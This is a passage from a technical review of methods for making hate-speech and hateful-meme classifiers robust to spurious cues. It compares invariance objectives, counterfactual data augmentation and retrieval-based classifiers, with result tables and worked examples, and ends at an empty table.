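| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

These gains are large compared with the drop of one to four points in average accuracy, but they depend on regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. A large network can memorize every training example, which leaves no group with a high loss for group DRO to reduce. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, ERM scored 37.8% and group DRO 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

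Group DRO fits the argument about unlisted cues less well than IRM does, as the meme example shows. If the groups are the two training environments, the worse one is the first, where the template agrees with 80% of the labels. The best classifier for that environment still follows the template, because it gives the template more weight (1.39) than the content (1.10). Arjovsky and colleagues point out more generally that minimizing the worst loss across environments amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. If the groups instead combine the label with the template, a classifier that follows the template is wrong on every meme in two of the four groups, so group DRO favors the content. But defining these groups, like measuring worst-group accuracy, requires knowing the cue in advance.

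### Making the sources look alike

Another family of methods tries to make the features of memes from different sources indistinguishable. In the adversarial version, a second network (the discriminator) tries to guess the source of a meme from its features, while the feature network learns to make it fail. The usual technique is gradient reversal, which takes the update that would help the discriminator and applies it to the feature network with the opposite sign. The statistical version adds a measure of the distance between sources to the loss. A common one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

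MMD(i, j) = ‖ average of k(Φ(x)) in source i − average of k(Φ(x)) in source j ‖²

Here k maps the features into a much larger space, where equal averages mean that the whole distributions match.

Both versions equalize the distribution of the features, P(Φ(x)), whereas IRM equalizes their relation to the label, P(y | Φ(x)). Arjovsky and colleagues object that alignment can enforce the wrong invariance, since a good feature may be more common in one source than in another. If 50% of posts on one forum are hateful and 5% on another, any feature that detects hate has to be distributed differently on the two, and aligning the distributions would damage it. In the meme example, alignment also fails to remove the bad feature, the template, because half the memes use it in both training environments and its frequency already matches.

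Alignment still has the practical advantage of needing no labels from a source, so an operator can include unlabeled posts from the community where the classifier will run.

### Toxic comments with a reversed correlation

In 2020, Adragna and colleagues tested IRM on abusive language in text alone, using Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news articles. Annotators had marked about 450,000 of the comments for whether they concerned any of 32 demographic groups. About 28% of the comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so a classifier could learn to treat a mention of the group as a sign of toxicity.

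For each of four identities, the researchers selected comments to build three artificial environments of equal size, two for training and one for testing. In each environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about the identity. The identity label matched the toxicity label for 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment, as with the template in the meme example. A pretrained language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each comment into a vector, and a logistic regression trained with either ERM or IRMv1 classified the vectors. (The paper prints "max" in the IRMv1 formula where it should have "min".) The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

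| Identity | In-domain: ERM | In-domain: IRM | Reversed test: ERM | Reversed test: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM improved accuracy on the reversed test by five to ten points for three identities, but lowered in-domain accuracy by three to six points. It also made error rates more similar between comments about an identity and other comments. For Black identity, the average gap in false positive and false negative rates fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points.

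IRM's result is weak in absolute terms. Its best score was 62.5%, and guessing gets 50% because the classes are balanced. To estimate what a fully invariant classifier could achieve, the researchers trained one on comments that mentioned none of the identities, and it reached 80.3%. They also tried 50 random combinations of training settings per method and chose among them partly by accuracy on the reversed test itself, which would be impossible for a community whose posts are still unlabeled. ERM was tuned the same way, but IRM has extra settings to tune, including λ, which ranged from 100 to 1,000,000. The researchers used logistic regression because they expected a simple model to learn the spurious cue more readily and so gain more from the penalty. The gain may therefore be smaller for today's networks.

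The neurodiverse category, which covers mental illness and intellectual disability, showed no gain, probably because Sentence-BERT's vectors represented this identity too faintly for ERM to exploit it much, so IRM had little to correct. A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers added an explicit marker for the identity to each comment's vector, so that the classifiers no longer had to infer it from the text. ERM's accuracy on the neurodiverse test then dropped from 63.0% to 47.0%, while IRM's dropped only from 62.5% to 56.8%. For the other three identities, the marker lowered ERM's accuracy by 8 to 14 points and IRM's by about two. IRM's smaller losses are the study's best evidence that the penalty worked as its designers intended.

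The researchers then asked which features IRM had used instead. They replaced Sentence-BERT with two simpler vectors for each comment, one the sum of its word vectors and the other their average. The two point in the same direction and differ only in length, and the sum is usually longer for a comment with more words. Averaged over the four identities, and with the marker included, the results were very different:

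| Comment vector | In-domain: ERM | In-domain: IRM | Reversed test: ERM | Reversed test: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5 | 80.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 50.0 |

Without information on comment length, IRM did no better than guessing, even in-domain. Adragna and colleagues conclude that the invariant feature was probably comment length. The evidence is indirect, because the two vectors also differ in scale, which affects how a regularized model trains. Length does not make a comment toxic, but its link to toxicity was stable across both training environments because both came from the same collection of news sites. The penalty only responds to links that vary between training environments, so it could not detect that this one was spurious. Adragna and colleagues warn that length would be less useful on Twitter, which limits the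 length of posts.

### Explicit and implicit hate in text

A more recent method, also for text alone, tries to separate what a post means from how its author expresses it. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) observe that classifiers trained on explicit hate, such as slurs and open insults, do poorly on hate that relies on sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language. They treat style as the spurious cue. Their method, CADET, divides a post's vector into four parts meant to represent the author's motivation, the target, the style and the context, such as the platform. The hate classifier uses only the motivation part.

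Several loss terms in CADET are meant to keep its four parts separate. CADET uses gradient reversal to remove information about the context from the motivation, target and style parts, and another term penalizes correlation among all four. A counterfactual term switches the style part from explicit to implicit, or the reverse, and penalizes any change in the prediction. CADET has no IRM penalty, and it needs a style label for each training post.

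CADET averaged an F1 of 0.815 across four datasets when trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate. The next best method, an earlier causal method called HateWATCH, averaged 0.70, and BERT, a standard language model, scored 0.59. When trained on implicit hate and tested on explicit hate, CADET averaged about 0.9. (For one dataset, AbuseEval, the results table has 0.99 and the running text 0.90.) GPT-4 also rewrote 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets in an implicit style, and human reviewers kept the 375 that preserved the meaning. CADET scored 0.76 on these and HateWATCH 0.68. This test is more convincing than the comparison between datasets because it changes the style but keeps the intent and target.

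It is less clear why CADET works. In the paper's ablation, removing the counterfactual term lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75, more than removing any other single term. But in the paper's printed formulas, switching the style does not change the motivation part, so this term would always be zero. The actual code presumably does something different. The other ablations are also erratic. F1 fell to 0.86 without the term for reconstructing the original post, but was 0.94 without that term and four others. Zhao and colleagues did not compare CADET with IRM, so their results support the broad idea of separating stable features from unstable ones more than any particular invariance objective.

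### The nearest tests with images and text

No one appears to have published a test of IRM or group DRO on hateful memes. The closest test of IRM is on misinformation in posts that also combine images and text. In *Robust Domain Misinformation Detection via Multi-modal Feature Alignment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used news events as environments. They trained on posts about three events and tested on a fourth within each of two datasets, Pheme and Twitter. In a third set of tests, they trained on one dataset and tested on an event from the other. The task in Pheme is to detect rumors about events such as the 2014 Sydney siege and the Ferguson unrest. In Twitter, it is to detect posts whose images misrepresent events such as Hurricane Sandy and the Boston Marathon bombing. The table gives average accuracy.

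| Training method | Pheme | Twitter | From one dataset to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7 | 65.5 | 53.5 |
| IRM | 74.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 |
| Adversarial alignment (EANN) | 75.0 | 68.5 | 55.1 |
| MMD alignment plus image-text matching (Liu and colleagues' method) | 76.0 | 70.1 | 56.0 |

IRM was within 1.4 points of ordinary training in all three columns, and both alignment methods did better. The full method by Liu and colleagues also pulls together the image and text vectors of genuine posts. With MMD alignment alone, it still reached 75.7% on Pheme and 68.7% on Twitter. The full method's scores rose a little further, to 76.7% and 71.5%, when it could use unlabeled posts from the new event.

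The averages hide large gains on some events and large losses on others. On posts about the Sochi Olympics, IRM reached 58.4% and ordinary training 40.1%. On the Malaysia event, IRM reached 71.9% and ordinary training 81.4%, and IRM also lost eight points on Hurricane Sandy. IRM clearly changed what the classifier relied on, but not always for the better. Some of the tests are also uninformative. A program that labels every post a non-rumor would get 88.0% on the Ferguson posts, slightly more than IRM's 87.5%. About two thirds of the Sochi posts are fake, so labeling every post fake would beat IRM's 58.4% there.

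Events may also be a hard case for the method. Three training events allow few comparisons, and each has its own vocabulary and pictures, so a cue from one event may not appear in another at all. Meme templates spread between communities, so researchers can observe how their link to hate varies. The method could therefore do better on memes than it did in this test.

Most meme datasets don't record where a meme came from, so a method that needs no real environments is appealing. Mai and Han (2026) propose one, CmIR, in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* and test it on sentiment, humor and sarcasm in videos with speech. CmIR creates artificial environments by adding increasingly strong random noise to the language, sound and video features. It then divides each feature vector into an "invariant" and a "spurious" part and predicts from the invariant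 part only. One loss term requires the invariant part to stay the same at every noise level, another keeps the two parts uncorrelated, and a third ensures that together they preserve the original information.

On a version of the sentiment dataset CMU-MOSI designed to test distribution shift, CmIR classified 84.4% of clips correctly as positive or negative, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier method. With seven grades of sentiment, the figures were 48.5% and 42.9%. On the ordinary CMU-MOSI test, removing the invariance term lowered two-class accuracy from 89.6% to 86.7%, and a network with none of the three terms got 85.8%. The method helps on these tasks, but there is reason to doubt that it would remove a template cue, because adding noise to a meme does not change how often its template accompanies hate. If the template is still recognizable at every noise level, a vector that encodes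 it satisfies the invariance term perfectly. CmIR's environments differ in signal quality, whereas IRM depends on environments that differ in the link between cue and label. Mai and Han's main comparisons don't include IRM.

*A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proves that a constrained form of CLIP's training objective is equivalent to IRM's. The proof assumes that the words in a caption divide cleanly into class words, which name the object, and context words, which describe its surroundings. It also assumes that the content an image shares with its caption divides in the same way.

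The proof suggests adding a training stage between CLIP's pretraining and its use. Chen and colleagues compiled separate vocabularies of classes and environments from a large set of captioned web images. They deleted the environment words from the captions, swapped captions between images of the same class, and continued training CLIP on a mixture of altered and original pairs. For example, deleting "beach" from the caption "a cow on a beach" means CLIP has to match the image to "cow" alone.

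Chen and colleagues tested the resulting model, CLIP-IRM, on five object-recognition benchmarks that involve changes of style or setting. None of the tests in the main text used harmful content. Among networks trained on the benchmarks' own training data, ERM averaged 71.8%, slightly ahead of IRM (71.6%) and group DRO (71.3%). Plain CLIP, with no training on the benchmarks, did far better, averaging 83.4% according to the paper, though its five scores average 84.4%. CLIP-IRM averaged 83.6% with a smaller image encoder and 88.0% with a larger one, so part of its lead over plain CLIP may come from the larger encoder. In a cleaner, paired comparison, they applied five methods for adapting CLIP with a few labeled examples to both plain CLIP and CLIP-IRM. With all five, CLIP-IRM was more accurate on new classes and on new datasets.

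Broad pretraining thus improved results on these benchmarks more than any invariance objective did, and adding an invariance objective to pretraining may help further. Applying the method to hateful memes would be difficult because it needs the two vocabularies. "Cow" and "beach" are easy to assign to one or the other, but the name of a religious group may be the target of an attack or only the meme's topic. Deleting the name from the caption could therefore remove either a spurious cue or the evidence of hate.

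## The case for breaking spurious links in the training data

Researchers can change the training memes instead of the training objective. In the invented example from the start, 90 of the 100 memes with a certain template are hateful. If someone makes a harmless counterpart for each of those 90, with the same picture and a different caption, the template appears in 90 hateful memes and 100 harmless ones. The rule "this template means hate" is then right for only 47% of them. Ordinary training no longer favors relying on the template alone, so no penalty or second environment is needed.

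Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples that have been edited to change their label. It can weaken even cues that IRM cannot detect, such as comment length in Civil Comments. Adding harmless versions of toxic comments at the same length would weaken the link between length and toxicity, even within one source.

No one has to list the cues in advance, either. If an editor changes only what makes a meme hateful, the two versions share everything else, such as the template, the font, a logo or the name of a group. Each shared feature then appears once with each label, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The editor only needs to recognize hate, which annotators have to do anyway.

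Kiela and colleagues added benign confounders to Hateful Memes because they were concerned that a classifier would pick up accidental links between hate and words such as "black" or "white". Lippe and colleagues showed their models these confounders more often than other memes during training, which improved performance.

### What two benign confounders rule out

Kiela and colleagues argue that if a hateful meme has both an image confounder and a text confounder, classifying all three correctly "will require multimodal reasoning". This is true only in a weak sense. A classifier does need both the image and the text, but it can score them separately and add the scores. In the skunk example, with a threshold of 1.5:

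| Meme | Correct label | Image score | Text score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk, "Love the way you smell today" | Hateful | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Skunk, "skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Roses, "Love the way you smell today" | Harmless | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither the image score nor the text score is enough alone, because the skunk and the sentence each appear with both labels. Adding the two scores classifies all three memes correctly, even though the classifier does not represent how the sentence's meaning differs over a skunk and over roses. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such a model additive. In an interactive model, the effect of the text on the score depends on the image.

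The causal measure by Miyanishi and Nguyen does not separate the two kinds of model either. If the additive classifier converts its totals into probabilities of 0.953, 0.047 and 0.047, the measure is 0.953 − (0.047 + 0.047), or about 0.86. That is close to the perfect score of 1, even though the underlying scores contain no interaction.

Miyanishi and Nguyen's 162 pairs contain 78 image confounders and 84 text confounders, and most of the pairs lack the second confounder. When a pair has only an image confounder, a classifier could tell the two memes apart by their pictures, without reading the caption. Across all 324 memes, a perfect image-only classifier could get 240 right (74%) and a perfect text-only classifier 246 (76%). An additive classifier could in principle get all of them right.

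Real single-input classifiers do much worse than these ceilings. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.53 for the best classifier that used only the image or only the text of Hateful Memes, compared with 0.80 for a generative VLM trained to reason about both. The confounders therefore make single cues unreliable. However, "image only" can be a misleading label because the caption is printed on the picture. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), CLIP did far better with the image alone than with the text alone, probably because it can read the caption in the image.

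### Examples that force a model to combine image and text

To rule out the additive solution, the training data need a fourth kind of meme. Kiela and colleagues' other example is a picture of a tumbleweed with the words "look how many people love you". Swapping its caption with the skunk's produces two odd but harmless memes:

| | "Love the way you smell today" | "Look how many people love you" |
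|---|---|---|
| Skunk | Hateful | Harmless |
| Tumbleweed | Harmless | Hateful |

No additive model can classify all four memes correctly. Let a₁ and a₂ be the scores of the two images, b₁ and b₂ the scores of the two texts, and t the threshold. Classifying the hateful memes correctly requires a₁ + b₁ > t and a₂ + b₂ > t, so the four scores must sum to more than 2t. Classifying the harmless memes correctly requires a₁ + b₂ ≤ t and a₂ + b₁ ≤ t, so the same sum must be at most 2t, which is a contradiction.

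The same argument covers larger sets of memes. Suppose a model can assign any score to each image and each text. Adding the scores then fails to separate hateful memes from harmless ones exactly when the data contain a ring of memes in which each image and each text appears once in a hateful meme and once in a harmless one. A hateful meme and its two confounders never form a ring by themselves, because the replacement image and the replacement text each appear only once.

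An additive solution may exist without the network having learned it, so Hessel and Lee devised a test for trained models, EMAP. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on every text in the test set combined with every image, including combinations that don't occur in the data.
2. For each text, average the scores over all images. For each image, average the scores over all texts.
3. For each real example, add its text average and its image average, then subtract the overall average.

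The result is the closest additive approximation to the model's scores. If accuracy falls when this approximation replaces the original scores, the model was using interactions to get answers right.

Suppose a model gives the hateful memes among the four above +2 and the harmless ones −2. Every average is zero, so the approximated scores are too, and the labels can only be guessed. For the skunk, the roses and their two captions, suppose the model gives the hateful meme +3 and the three harmless combinations −2. The approximated scores are then 1.75, −0.75, −0.75 and −3.25. All four labels are still correct, so EMAP would show no benefit from interaction in this set.

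Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on tasks designed to require interaction. On artificial data, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, about the level of guessing. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures balanced so that the question alone is a poor guide to the answer, the LXMERT model fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. They then tested seven unbalanced tasks on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. Removing the interactions usually made little or no difference on these tasks, even for networks that outperformed a simple additive model.

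None of the seven tasks involved hateful memes, and the scores in the original Hateful Memes paper leave it unclear how much interaction between image and text helps. Early fusion models did better than late fusion, which is additive, but most of them also used a better image encoder. Late fusion reached an AUROC of 69.3 with ordinary image features. MMBT-Grid, an early fusion model with the same kind of features, reached 69.5, and the version with object-detector features reached 73.8. So the advantage of early fusion may come largely from better image features, or from what the network can do with them, and not from interaction alone.

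Later designs build interaction between image and text into the network. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) multiplies features of CLIP's image vector by features of its text vector and classifies the resulting matrix of products. It reached an AUROC of 85.8 on Hateful Memes. Because a product is not additive, the network can represent the skunk and tumbleweed memes correctly. The AUROC alone doesn't show how often the network needs that interaction, but running EMAP on it would.

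### Neutral counterparts made by a generator

Making confounders by hand is slow. Kiela and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 27 minutes per finished meme, or about 4,500 hours for the 10,000 memes in the dataset. In August 2025, a team with a grant from Singapore's Ministry of Education published a method for automating the work and used it to make 2,479 neutral counterparts of hateful memes.

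First, a vision-language model describes the background picture. A language model then judges separately whether the caption and the described picture are hateful. This sorts memes into four types: a hateful caption on a harmless picture, a harmless caption on a hateful picture, both hateful, and neither hateful on its own. The method concentrates on the first type. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the caption so that it is no longer hateful but still mentions the group the original attacked. A Gemini model then draws a new meme from the picture's description and the new caption.

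Keeping the group's name in the counterparts is a sensible way to stop a classifier from treating the name as a sign of hate. But the counterparts give the classifier little practice in combining image and text, because the hate in the originals came from the caption. Human reviewers found this to be true of every original in a sample of 200 pairs. Gemini also generates a new picture for each counterpart, so the two versions share a subject but not an image.

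The team retrained seven models with the new memes and tested them in-domain. Each figure has a margin of about two points.

| Model | Input | Accuracy: original → with counterparts | F1: original → with counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Text | 58.5 → 58.4 | 55.0 → 58.5 |
| BERT | Text | 59.1 → 58.2 | 55.5 → 58.0 |
| RoBERTa | Text | 58.9 → 57.1 | 47.2 → 52.5 |
| ViT | Image | 56.6 → 58.6 | 53.3 → 53.6 |
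| BEiT | Image | 57.9 → 58.6 | 53.4 → 55.4 |
| DeiT | Image | 56.0 → 57.7 | 52.6 → 52.0 |
| CLIP | Both | 58.3 → 58.6 | 47.7 → 51.8 |

F1 rose for six of the seven models, while accuracy barely changed. The researchers attribute the gains to less reliance on superficial features, but class balance may also explain them. Adding 2,479 harmless memes made the training data more imbalanced, so the researchers discarded some memes to compensate. If they did this only for the extended data, the models may have become more likely to predict "hateful", which can raise F1 without raising accuracy. A fair control would rebalance the original memes the same way, without adding the harmless counterparts.

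A larger model made more difference than the new memes. InternVL2, a generative VLM with eight billion parameters, reached 68.1% accuracy after fine-tuning on the original memes, about ten points more than CLIP with the counterparts. The team also tried replacing the labels "hateful" and "harmless" with a score from 0 to 9. InternVL2's accuracy fell to 65.3%, though only about 2,000 memes had the new scores.

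None of this shows that the counterparts help out-of-domain, where breaking a spurious link should matter most. The researchers list their use of a single dataset as a limitation. An in-domain test can also understate the benefit, because a spurious cue still predicts the label there and a classifier that stops using it loses accuracy.

### Recording the decisive cue

In September 2026, Sharma and Patil released MemeCF, a collection of 9,895 memes that records which small detail decides each label. It covers three tasks: hate (3,289 memes), harm (3,018) and sarcasm (3,588). For every meme, GPT-5.5 wrote a label, named the decisive detail, proposed the smallest edit that would reverse the label, and explained why. Three other models checked its answers, and people reviewed those that passed.

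One hateful meme has the caption "you can hide but you can't run" over a picture of an elderly woman. Her age makes the meme hateful, so the proposed edit replaces her with a younger woman. Other edits would make a harmless meme hateful. In the hate task, the edit changes only the text for 2,783 memes, only the image for 377, and both for 129.

The third category doesn't contain examples that force a model to learn interactions. In one such meme, the caption includes "Chinese virus" and Donald Trump wears a conical hat. According to the annotation, either detail is enough to make the meme harmful, so both must be removed to make it harmless. An additive model can handle this with a lower threshold. To force a model to learn interactions, an example would need two edits that each make the meme harmless but together make it hateful again, and MemeCF doesn't record such cases.

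A more basic difference between MemeCF and counterfactual augmentation is that MemeCF's edits exist only as descriptions. Nobody drew the edited memes, and classifiers trained on MemeCF see only the original images and texts. The dataset therefore doesn't break any spurious links in training, although someone could use it to do so.

The labels should be treated with some caution. HarMeme supplied about a third of the harm task's data, and in a separate test by Sharma and Patil, GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on only 69.5% of HarMeme's test memes. The checks by other models and people presumably removed many errors, but they may also have removed the memes on which reasonable people disagree.

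Sharma and Patil's classifier, MemePIVOT, tries to find decisive details without using the annotations. It keeps CLIP unchanged and has two branches. The global branch uses CLIP's vectors for the whole image and the whole text. The local branch compares each word with each patch of the picture, leaving out patches that mostly contain printed text. The cost of matching word i with patch j is one minus the similarity of their vectors:

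Dᵢⱼ = 1 − qᵢ · pⱼ

The network then uses a calculation called optimal transport to find the best overall matching between words and patches. It can assign any without a good match to a "dustbin". A small transformer combines the matched words and patches into one vector.

Each branch then produces an amount of evidence for each label, e₀ for harmless and e₁ for hateful. The probability of hate is (e₁ + 1) / (e₀ + e₁ + 2), and the uncertainty is 2 / (e₀ + e₁ + 2). With e₁ = 8 and e₀ = 0, the probability is 90% and the uncertainty is 0.2. If e₁ is 1 instead, the probability falls to 67% and the uncertainty rises to 0.67. A final network weighs the two branches by their evidence, their uncertainty and how much they disagree.

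Sharma and Patil added the parts one at a time on HarMeme and trained each version three times:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global branch only | 84.6 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| + local branch | 85.9 | 91.1 | 79.5 |
| + evidence-based fusion | 87.2 | 92.1 | 81.5 |
| + optimal-transport loss | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.7 |

The full 3.5-point gain in accuracy is about 12 of the 354 test memes. The comparison is also in-domain, so the gain may come partly from details specific to HarMeme. "Dishwasher" is a small detail too, and MemePIVOT's loss doesn't discourage the network from learning that this word combined with a picture of a woman means misogyny. On MemeCF's hate task, where small details should matter most, MemePIVOT reached 71.4% accuracy and Hate-CLIPper 71.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

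The test across datasets is more relevant. Sharma and Patil trained MemePIVOT and three earlier meme classifiers on PrideMM, a set of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement labelled for hate, and tested them on Hateful Memes:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMDetect | 54.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| MemeCLIP | 57.8 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| ISSUES | 58.0 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| MemePIVOT | 61.1 | 62.9 | 63.6 |

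MemePIVOT was 3.1 points more accurate than the best of the others. MemeCF takes 1,554 of its memes from Hateful Memes, so a model trained on MemeCF could have been trained on some of the test memes or their confounders. The transferred model avoids this problem because its labelled training data came only from PrideMM. CLIP's pretraining data may include some of the stock photographs, but MemeCLIP also uses CLIP.

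The result therefore supports MemePIVOT's design, but not the use of counterfactual data, which played no part in it. The improvement is also small, and the score remains low. MemePIVOT reached 76.9% on PrideMM itself, but its 61.1% on Hateful Memes is below the 62.8% that a text-only model reached in 2020 after training on that dataset.

### Links that editing misses and links that it adds

The main objection to edited data is that they break only the links their makers thought of. The argument that a minimal edit balances every other feature holds only for the parts the edit leaves unchanged, while the replaced part keeps its links to the label. If an editor changes only the captions, the pictures appear with both labels, but a phrase from the original captions may still appear only in hateful memes. The 2025 pipeline preserved group names because its designers expected a classifier to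 misuse them, but it had no similar rule for slang, punctuation or joke formulas.

Editing both the image and the text of a meme would help, though it is harder. *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing* (2025) addresses a related task, judging the sentiment that an image-text post expresses towards a named target. It notes that earlier work on sarcasm rewrote only the text, but that its own task requires changing the image as well, because otherwise the two may express different sentiments. Even editing both can't balance a feature that rarely occurs in the training memes, such as the logos that CLIP associates with harmlessness.

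Edits can also create new spurious cues. All 2,479 generated counterparts are harmless and come from the same image generator. If its pictures have a recognizable texture or lettering, a classifier can learn to treat that style as a sign of harmlessness, and might then miss hateful posts made with the same generator. The generator also left out the caption in 7 of the 200 sampled pairs, which gives the classifier another easy cue. Human editors can leave traces too, because the replacement captions in Hateful Memes belong to harmless memes and may differ in style from captions that annotators copied from real memes.

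Supporters of augmentation can reply that these faults come from one-sided editing. If a generator also redraws the original hateful memes, its style appears with both labels and predicts neither. The edits in MemeCF would come close to this balance if someone drew them, since 5,359 would make a positive example negative and 4,536 would do the reverse. But those 4,536 edits would require making new hateful, harmful or sarcastic memes, and a commercial generator may refuse to produce the hateful ones.

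Caption swaps avoid most of these problems. Exchanging the captions of two hateful memes requires no new text or pictures. If both results are harmless, each picture and each caption appears once with each label across the four memes, and a classifier can't label all four correctly by adding separate scores for picture and caption. The 1,300 multimodal hateful memes in the Hateful Memes training set could be paired for 650 swaps. Annotators would still have to label the results, because some captions remain hateful over almost any picture.

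A more basic difficulty is that balanced data no longer resemble what people post. Hessel and Lee warn that rebalancing posts from a social network can hide real trends in how people use images and text. If 90% of the memes with a certain template are hateful on the platform where a classifier will run, balancing the data so that the template no longer predicts hate discards useful evidence. Editing the data protects the classifier if that link changes, but lowers its accuracy for as long as the link holds.

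## The case for retrieval and updating instead of fixed invariance

Invariance objectives and balanced training data both settle which features a classifier relies on before deployment. Supporters of retrieval and updating consider this the wrong aim for memes, which change too quickly for any fixed set of features to stay reliable. An invariance objective can only compare sources that already exist. If a forum turns a harmless cartoon animal into a racist signal next month, existing memes will not reveal the change, and a classifier that has learned to ignore the animal will miss the hate unless it gets new information.

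A retrieval-based classifier looks up each new meme in an external bank of labelled examples or written explanations and bases its decision on the closest entries. Moderators can add an entry, correct a label or delete a misleading example, and the change applies from the next post. On this view, nobody has to predict which cues will turn out to be spurious, as long as errors can be corrected quickly. Learnable steering vectors, which shift a network's internal activations, can also adapt a model without changing its original weights.

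### A bank of examples that can grow

A bank of examples is only useful if the memes most similar to a new one usually share its label. CLIP's vectors don't guarantee this. A hateful meme and its benign confounder have the same picture or the same caption, so their vectors are close together even though their labels differ. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, introduced a training method, RGCL, that moves such pairs apart. It works as follows:

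1. CLIP, whose weights stay fixed, converts the picture and the caption of each training meme into vectors. A small trainable network combines the two into a single vector g. The vectors and labels of all the training memes form the bank.
2. For each training meme, the system retrieves the most similar meme with the same label, g⁺.
3. It also retrieves the most similar meme with the opposite label. This is the "hard negative", and it is often a confounder. Other opposite-label memes from the same training batch serve as easier negatives.
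4. The small network learns to move g towards g⁺ and away from all the negatives.
5. After each pass through the training data, the system recomputes the bank, because the vectors have moved.

The loss for step 4 is

L = −log( exp(sim(g, g⁺)) / [ exp(sim(g, g⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(g, g⁻)) ] )

where the sum covers all the negatives g⁻, and sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a meme has a similarity of 0.8 to its same-label neighbour and 0.9 to a confounder, with no other negatives. The loss is 0.74. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the second to −0.7, the loss falls to 0.18. RGCL adds this to the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier that uses the same vector. (The paper's formula for the combined loss omits the minus sign in front of the cross-entropy.)

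To classify a new meme, the system retrieves its K nearest neighbours from the bank and takes a weighted vote:

P(hateful) = σ( Σₖ yₖ · sₖ )

Here sₖ is the similarity of neighbour k, yₖ is 1 if that neighbour is hateful and −1 if it is harmless, and σ converts the total into a probability. Mei and colleagues used ten neighbours, but this example uses three. If two hateful neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 and a harmless one has 0.8, the total is 0.7 and the probability of hate is 67%. A moderator who thinks this is wrong can add two similar harmless memes to the bank without changing the network. If each has a similarity of 0.95, they displace the two weakest neighbours, the total becomes −1.0 and the probability drops to 27%.

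On Hateful Memes, RGCL raised the accuracy of a Hate-CLIPper classifier from 76.0% to 78.8% and its AUROC from 85.5 to 87.0. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points without the hard negatives and by 1.5 points without the retrieved same-label neighbours. In 2020, Lippe and colleagues found that a contrastive loss with randomly chosen negatives made their classifier worse, so the choice of negatives seems to matter.

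The evidence for a larger gain on confounders is thin. Mei and colleagues picked out 24 confounder memes from the validation set, and accuracy on these rose with RGCL from 66.7% to 83.3%, or from 16 correct to 20. Even if RGCL corrected four memes and spoiled none, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. The vectors did change as intended in the three examples the paper shows, where the hateful memes' similarities to their confounders fell from between 0.70 and 0.91 to between −0.57 and −1.00.

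To test updating, Mei and colleagues trained the network on HarMeme, the set of memes about COVID-19 politics, and tested it on Hateful Memes with two banks. The table gives AUROC.

| Network trained on HarMeme | Bank of HarMeme memes | Bank of Hateful Memes training memes |
|---|---|---|
| Without RGCL | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| With RGCL | 60.0 | 66.6 |

With RGCL, changing the bank added 6.6 points without retraining, but this closed only a quarter of the gap to a network trained on Hateful Memes itself, which scored 86.7. Without RGCL, 8,500 labelled examples from the right dataset didn't help at all. New examples are of little use if the network can't match the new meme to the ones that resemble it in the relevant way. Retrieval therefore still requires the link between being similar and having the same label to hold across sources.

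### Retrieval with a generative model

*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to generative VLMs. Its system, RA-HMD, which reached 82.1% in-domain accuracy on Hateful Memes, is trained in two stages.

In the first stage, the VLM learns the task through LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. It learns both to generate the correct word, "hateful" or "benign", and to provide a final internal state that a small network can turn into a useful vector for a logistic classifier. In the second stage, only the small network and the classifier continue to learn, using a contrastive loss like RGCL's with one same-label neighbour and one hard negative.

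Combining all the objectives in a single stage worked less well, with an in-domain accuracy of 77.8% on Hateful Memes. Removing the second stage lowered accuracy on Hateful Memes by 0.7 points in-domain and by 2.6 points out-of-domain, where the first stage had used HarMeme.

The finished system can classify a meme in three ways: by the word it generates, with the logistic classifier, or by a vote among the 20 nearest neighbours in a bank. In-domain, the three differ by no more than 0.3 points on Hateful Memes. When the system has learned from one dataset and the test uses the other, they differ greatly:

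| Way of classifying | Trained on HarMeme, tested on Hateful Memes | Trained on Hateful Memes, tested on HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
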